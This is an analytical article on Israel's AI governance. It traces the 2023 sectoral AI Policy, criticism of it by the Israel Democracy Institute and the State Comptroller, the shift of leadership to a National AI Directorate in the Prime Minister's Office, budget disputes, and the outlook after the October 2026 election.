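Akunis left the ministry three months later. The cabinet had still not approved the policy when the State Comptroller of Israel finished its audit. The policy therefore rested on the minister's own decision and the general leadership role that Resolution 212 had given the ministry, so regulators outside the ministry could treat it as advice. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, lists the policy as "enacted" by the government, which makes it sound more binding than it was.

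### The debate over soft, sectoral rules

The drafters mainly argued that a general law would be premature because AI was changing faster than regulators could write rules and its uses carried very different risks. Levin said that Israel should act gradually and in line with other countries, to avoid depriving the public of new products or limiting Israeli industry. The IAPP gives an economic reason for caution. High-tech companies produce 18% of Israel's GDP and half its exports, and they would have to follow an Israeli AI law on top of foreign ones.

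This is a good argument against a law unlike any other country's, but a weaker one against a law modelled on the EU's. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues noted that Israeli exporters have to meet foreign standards anyway. Without similar rules at home, they argued, Israelis would have less protection than the exporters' foreign customers, and Israel could become a "backyard" for testing products that other countries ban. They wanted Israel to adopt at least the prohibitions in the EU's draft law, including those on real-time biometric identification and on social scoring by public authorities, with narrow exceptions for national security.

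Cahane made a more limited criticism in his own article. He agreed with the drafters that it was too early for an Israeli AI law but thought they should be preparing for one. He also objected that the draft did not name any uses of AI that should always be illegal. Cahane co-wrote the institute's reply, so the two criticisms are not independent.

The institute also doubted that voluntary principles would work when they conflicted with profits. A company has commercial reasons to make its product reliable, but it may have fewer reasons to make it fair. The institute's example was a credit-scoring company whose opaque model discriminates between customers. The drafters could answer that discrimination law still applies to such a company. But they acknowledge in the policy that errors in opaque systems are hard to detect, so a customer might never have enough evidence to use that law.

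They also argued that sandboxes, which offer companies relief from regulation, are less attractive when there are few rules to escape. This is less of a problem in banking or medicine, where companies already face strict rules.

Enforcement is a problem even where a regulator exists. The IAPP's article doubted that regulators other than the Privacy Protection Authority had the skills to write guidance on AI, and expected some to avoid enforcing it without a specific legal power. It also questioned whether the government would fund the center properly during a war. It predicted that contracts with foreign clients would influence Israeli companies much more than the policy would.

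The institute also warned that under sectoral regulation some uses of AI would have no regulator, while different regulators might make conflicting rules for the same technology. The center and the forum of regulators are meant to prevent conflicts, but they cannot help much where no regulator is responsible. The policy's only real answer to that problem is the periodic review of horizontal legislation. The institute preferred to combine a general law on prohibitions and basic rights with sectoral rules for the details. This seems the stronger position, because it keeps the flexibility the drafters wanted and covers companies with no sectoral regulator.

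The institute also thought that leaving out the public sector would create duplication and contradictions, because government bodies buy many of the same systems as private companies. The drafters responded with the separate policy for government.

By the time the State Comptroller reported in November 2024, the EU's draft had become law, and the Comptroller concluded that Israel was lagging behind. The audit praised the ministry for establishing a knowledge center but warned that the lack of regulation created risks. The Comptroller asked the two ministries to update the principles, seek the cabinet's approval and consider either legislation like the EU's or sectoral rules like those in the United States, Britain and Australia. Israel had not put key parts of the policy into either kind of rule, the Comptroller found. This criticism is serious even for supporters of the sectoral approach,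 because that approach depends on regulators making rules where they find a need.

The institute's paper also called for the Justice Ministry to take over any framework legislation, because the science ministry's purpose is to promote industry. The final policy instead left the science ministry in the lead, with the Justice Ministry as its partner.

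## From the ministry to the Prime Minister's Office: AI policy after 2023

During 2024 and 2025 the ministry and its partners carried out several parts of the 2023 AI Policy, mostly through guidance and pilot projects. In September 2025 the cabinet gave the lead on AI to a new unit in the Prime Minister's Office, the National AI Directorate. The Directorate's fields include regulation, but it is not clear that the ministry has lost its responsibility for it.

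### What followed from the 2023 policy

The policy's main proposal was the AI Policy Coordination Center, an expert body to advise regulators. The ministry set it up as the Center for AI Regulation and Policy, according to Rita Golstein-Galperin's 2025 study for the Israel Democracy Institute, *הטמעת בינה מלאכותית בשירות הציבורי הישראלי*. It is unclear when the center started work. The State Comptroller praised the ministry in November 2024 for establishing it, but CTech's *Prime Minister's Office seeks control over public sector AI*, published at about the same time, still describes it as "planned". By December 2024 the ministry had hired Yosef Gedalyahu, one of the policy's drafters, to manage AI regulation.

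In July 2025 the center announced a platform for trials and regulatory sandboxes, together with the Innovation Authority, the Regulatory Authority and the Finance and Justice ministries. This was a first step towards the experiments the 2023 policy had recommended.

The risk management tool was planned as a voluntary method for companies, but in June 2025 the ministry, the National Digital Agency and the Justice Ministry instead published a draft guide for public bodies, for comment, on managing risk and using AI responsibly. The government's lawyers were also drafting a directive from the attorney general to ministries' legal advisers. The Digital Agency began a data and AI strategy for the public sector in 2024, but as of October 2025 it had not been formally approved or published.

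Regulators had also begun to act in their own fields. In April 2025 the Privacy Protection Authority published guidance on how privacy law applies to AI systems. The guidance may matter more to companies than anything the center has produced, because it interprets a law they already have to obey. The Justice Ministry's report on AI in financial services is another example of the sectoral approach. Israel also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, though the convention binds only countries that ratify it.

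The ministry's programme of AI projects in government had clearer results. The nine projects it chose with the Digital Agency included a Justice Ministry system for supervising non-profit organisations. About 23,000 of these organisations need a certificate of proper management each year for purposes such as qualifying for public benefits and tenders. In 2024 the registrar introduced software that checks the applications and flags suspicious ones for inspectors. Golstein-Galperin reports that the average response time fell from 45 days to one hour. In July 2025 a second call offered NIS 40 million for larger projects.

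### The National Program paper of 2025

The ministry had promised the State Comptroller an updated national plan by mid-2025. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated April 2025 and posted online in May, was probably that plan. The programme was based on the TELEM Forum's work, and the ministry was one of eight participating bodies and was not in charge. A "central directorate" ran the programme, with advice from a scientific committee under Yoav Shoham, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the Israeli AI company AI21. This directorate was part of the TELEM programme and had no connection with the later one in the Prime Minister's Office.

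The ministry's share came mainly from Resolutions 212 and 173, under which it dealt with regulation, ethics, representation in international forums and the use of AI in public services. The programme adopted the 2023 AI Policy's approach to regulation and called for sandboxes in heavily regulated fields. It also set a new objective of having ministries such as education, health and transport prepare for AI's effects on their fields.

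The paper describes the programme as achieving impressive results in every area. This is hard to accept given the State Comptroller's audit five months earlier, and the paper itself lists a shortage of computing power among Israel's main problems.

### How the lead moved

By then the Prime Minister's Office had been trying to take over for months.

| Date | Step | Status | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
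| About November 2024 | National AI Council | Proposal | NIS 7 million for 2025–26 |
| About August 2025 | Nagel committee's report | Recommendation | NIS 25 billion over five years |
| 21 September 2025 | Resolution 3375, creating the Directorate | Cabinet decision | NIS 120 million for 2025–26 |
| 12 October 2025 | Erez Askal named as head | Announcement | – |
| 17 May 2026 | Preliminary work plan | Cabinet decision | 5,000 processors a year, 2027–32 |
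| 16 June 2026 | National programme | Cabinet decision | Goal of 100,000 processors |
| 9 August 2026 | Launch of the programme | Public event | – |

The Prime Minister's Office made the first proposal under Yossi Shelley, its director-general at the time. The proposal would have created a council with five staff, overseen by the directors-general of several ministries, including the science ministry. According to CTech, it would also have amended Section 3 of Resolution 173 to move the regulatory center from the ministry to the council. Globes reported that the TELEM Forum had fallen out with the prime minister and with officials in the Finance Ministry's Accountant General's office, who then decided with Shelley to found a directorate.

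Benjamin Netanyahu next appointed a committee under Jacob Nagel, a professor and reserve brigadier general. According to JNS's *Netanyahu launches national AI strategy committee*, the committee's task already included proposing a new agency under the Prime Minister's Office, so it was unlikely to recommend that the ministry keep leading AI policy.

Nagel's committee asked for at least NIS 25 billion over five years, or about a quarter of a percent of Israel's GDP each year. About NIS 18 billion would go to computing, energy and operations, including 60,000 Nvidia processors within two years, NIS 3.5 billion to education and recruitment, and NIS 3 billion to regulation, data and other projects. The committee also wanted a lean directorate with powers set out in law and 25 to 30 core staff, paid NIS 70,000–95,000 a month. The directorate would coordinate other bodies without replacing them.

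In Resolution 3375, the cabinet accepted the proposed structure but not the proposed funding. It gave the Directorate 20 posts, told its head to negotiate their terms of employment, and left the national programme's budget to be agreed later with the finance minister. Golstein-Galperin points out that the government paid for the Directorate partly by cutting posts and budgets across other ministries. The committee had warned against this because it would make the Directorate much harder to set up.

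The resolution also moved the post of head of the science ministry's AI division to the Prime Minister's Office, about a year after the ministry had told the State Comptroller that it had created the division. The National Digital Agency, the science ministry's partner on AI in government, moved there too, from the Economy Ministry.

Erez Askal (spelled Eskel by Israel National News), a reserve brigadier general who had commanded the army's visual intelligence unit, became the Directorate's first head. The cabinet was supposed to approve a national plan within 120 days, according to Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government*. If counted from the resolution, the 120 days ended in mid-January 2026, so the June programme was about five months late.

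The cabinet approved a preliminary work plan in May. JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators* describes it as a plan to attract researchers back to Israel, give universities and the public sector access to advanced processors, and set up centres to develop applications. The much broader June programme added a national quantum computer, a mechanism for dealing with changes in the labour market, a National AI Institute and work on robotics, cyber defence and deepfakes.

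The Jerusalem Post's *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented* dates Netanyahu's public launch of the programme to 9 August, after the election campaign had begun. At a press conference three days later, Askal gave some details, such as 30 hours of AI lessons a year for eighth and ninth graders. The Directorate also planned to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, three of whom had agreed so far.

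### Who holds regulation

Earlier resolutions had given regulation to the science ministry, but Section 2 of Resolution 3375 listed regulation among the Directorate's main fields. When the Prime Minister's Office announced Askal's appointment, it said the Directorate would promote regulation and advise ministries on regulatory matters, according to The Jerusalem Post.

This is not a full transfer. In her introduction, Golstein-Galperin lists changes to the Digital Agency and to the post of AI division head, but not to the center, which the 2024 proposal would have moved. None of the eight key provisions of the June 2026 programme listed by Israel National News mentions regulation.

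Most likely, the Directorate now sets the general direction, while the ministry keeps the center and the 2023 AI Policy. The Justice Ministry keeps its legal role, which never depended on the science ministry's leadership. Banking, health and other regulators keep their own powers, and the Directorate, like the center, can only advise them.

In practice the Directorate may still have more influence, because its head reports to the prime minister. Its interest in regulation also seems to differ from the ministry's. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI*, the Directorate wanted rules that would bring order to the field without stifling innovation, and it saw itself partly as a "plumber" that would clear away red tape. The 2023 policy also seeks to protect innovation, but it includes principles on discrimination, explanations and accountability. In November 2026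 Askal did call for trustworthy AI with clear responsibility for its results. If the center is still at the ministry, though, most of the detailed work on these questions is done outside the Directorate.

### The case for central control

Netanyahu argued that AI would affect the economy, security, health and education, and that Israel could become a leading power in it "just as we did with cyber". He had used the same structure in 2014, when he announced a cyber directorate in his own office. Askal said that the next few years would determine which countries led in AI and which had to rely on technology developed elsewhere.

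The delays and the lack of overall responsibility that the State Comptroller had criticised are the strongest evidence for central control. A small science ministry was poorly placed to make the education or transport ministries change their plans. A body under the prime minister has a better chance of doing so, if the prime minister is willing to spend time on it.

The cyber example also shows the limits of this approach. The cyber directorate grew from a small bureau into an organisation with hundreds of employees, but it spent years disputing its responsibilities with the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. After more than a decade, it still had no law setting out its powers. The Jerusalem Post expected the AI Directorate to face similar problems, including possible conflict with the cyber directorate.

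Golstein-Galperin questions whether the Prime Minister's Office is the right place for AI policy. The office traditionally coordinates ministries rather than running programmes. Nagel's committee also wanted a coordinating body, but by August 2026 the Directorate was issuing its own tenders.

### Overlap and missing detail

The clearest case of overlap is quantum computing. Globes reported in August 2026 that the Innovation Authority already had a national quantum programme worth NIS 1.1 billion. The authority had also invited proposals to build an Israeli quantum computer by 2029, with NIS 100 million for 2026. The government had named it the lead body in the field, with a further NIS 1.25 billion planned over five years. The Directorate then published a separate tender for a quantum computer, without a budget. One person in the field told Globes that the duplication was embarrassing potential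 foreign partners.

Globes was only partly fair in presenting this as the Directorate acting on its own, because the programme that the cabinet had approved in June included a national quantum computer. Ministers had therefore created at least some of the confusion themselves, and it was foreseeable. When The Jerusalem Post asked in October 2025 whether the Directorate would deal with quantum computing, the Prime Minister's Office did not answer before publication.

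The same problem affects AI strategy more widely. In April 2026, a month before the cabinet approved the Directorate's work plan, the Israel Innovation Authority published its own draft strategy, *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), with targets and steps for industry. The authority comes under the science minister, so the ministry still has a large indirect stake in AI. But Shoham and Ziv Katzir, who had managed the authority's AI programme, had both resigned by August.

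The other main criticism was that the programme had no itemised budget. Askal's team spoke of "dozens" or "hundreds" of millions of shekels for particular projects. Officials in the Finance Ministry's Budget Department found the plan unconvincing and worried that both the TELEM Forum and the Directorate were responsible for buying processors. Most of the critics Globes quoted were anonymous, but the missing figures support their complaint.

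Meeting the goal of 100,000 processors would cost $13.5 billion at $135,000 each, well above Nagel's five-year budget. Globes reported that officials would settle for 3,000–6,000 more for government and universities and encourage private companies to buy tens of thousands for industry. This is consistent with the June decision, which set a national goal but did not commit the state to buying all the processors. Privately bought processors would also need electricity, and in August the electricity regulator suspended approval of new grid connections for data centres for four months.

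### NIS 120 million and NIS 3 billion

The Directorate's two reported budgets pay for different things. The NIS 120 million in Resolution 3375 covers salaries and running costs, with NIS 13 million for the rest of 2025 and NIS 107 million for 2026. Golstein-Galperin gives this breakdown, although her introduction assigns the whole NIS 120 million to 2026. Port2Port also gives the sum for the two years together, so the breakdown is probably right. From 2027 the annual amount falls to NIS 15 million according to Golstein-Galperin, or NIS 13 million according to The Jerusalem Post.

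Globes put the Directorate's 2026 budget at NIS 3 billion, which must include spending on the programme itself, chiefly on processors. If the figure is right, the Directorate had three times as much for one year as the TELEM partners had received for their two phases combined, but still less than the NIS 5 billion a year that Nagel's plan implied.

Some of this may not be new money. The Directorate had expected NIS 2.5 billion for processors, plus NIS 1.1 billion that the government had originally approved for the universities' budget committee. The Finance Ministry then decided to combine the sums, so the increase would be only NIS 1 billion. Globes does not explain how these amounts add up to NIS 3 billion, so the total is much less certain than the NIS 120 million.

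### After the election of October 2026

Israel held an election on 27 October 2026. On 6 December Gadi Eisenkot, leader of the Yashar party, told the president that he had formed a government, but the Knesset had not yet voted on it. According to The Levant Files' *Eisenkot Announces Formation of Israel’s New Government, With Knesset Vote Still Pending* (2026), he might initially have the support of only 47 of the 120 members and need Arab parties' votes to take office. Netanyahu remained prime minister pending the Knesset vote. Gila Gamliel was still science minister on 15 November, and presumably remained so on 6 December as a member of the outgoing government.

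Her successor was not yet known. The Levant Files' list of the emerging cabinet on 6 December did not include a science minister, and neither did the earlier list in i24NEWS's *Eisenkot seals 'Change Bloc' coalition pacts as emerging cabinet lineup takes shape* (2026). Both lists were provisional. Naftali Bennett was listed as finance minister on 1 December, but after six lawmakers broke with him, Liran Avisar Ben-Horin had replaced him by 6 December.

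Eisenkot also planned to cut the number of ministries from 31 to 24 or fewer. The Jerusalem Post's *Diaspora to be merged into Aliyah Ministry under Gadi Eisenkot government* noted on 1 December that none of the closures would take effect automatically if Eisenkot failed to form a government. On 7 December NEWSru.co.il's *Правительство Айзенкота намерено закрыть 7 министерств* (2026), citing Globes, reported that the heritage and settlements ministries would close. Diaspora affairs, social equality and regional cooperation would join other ministries, and labour would merge with welfare. The science ministry is not on this list, so it will probably survive, but this is uncertain because the article gives a total of seven ministries and clearly accounts for only six.

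On 9 November, after the election, the Directorate launched the National AI Institute, which the cabinet had approved in June. According to i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026), the institute planned to choose ten problems in its first year, such as traffic on Highway 6 or the teaching of fourth-grade mathematics, and put solutions to five of them into use within that year.

Those plans now depend on a new government. During the campaign, Likud promised that one of its candidates, the entrepreneur Oren Dobronsky, would be responsible for AI, but Likud is not part of Eisenkot's coalition. The Directorate's managers had hoped for a larger budget after the election, while Globes warned that the unit might not survive in its existing form. It has little legal protection, because Resolution 3375 only required its head to examine whether it needed a law. Unless the new cabinet decides otherwise,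 the Directorate will pass to Eisenkot along with the Prime Minister's Office. The cabinet would need only another resolution to close it or return its work to the ministry.
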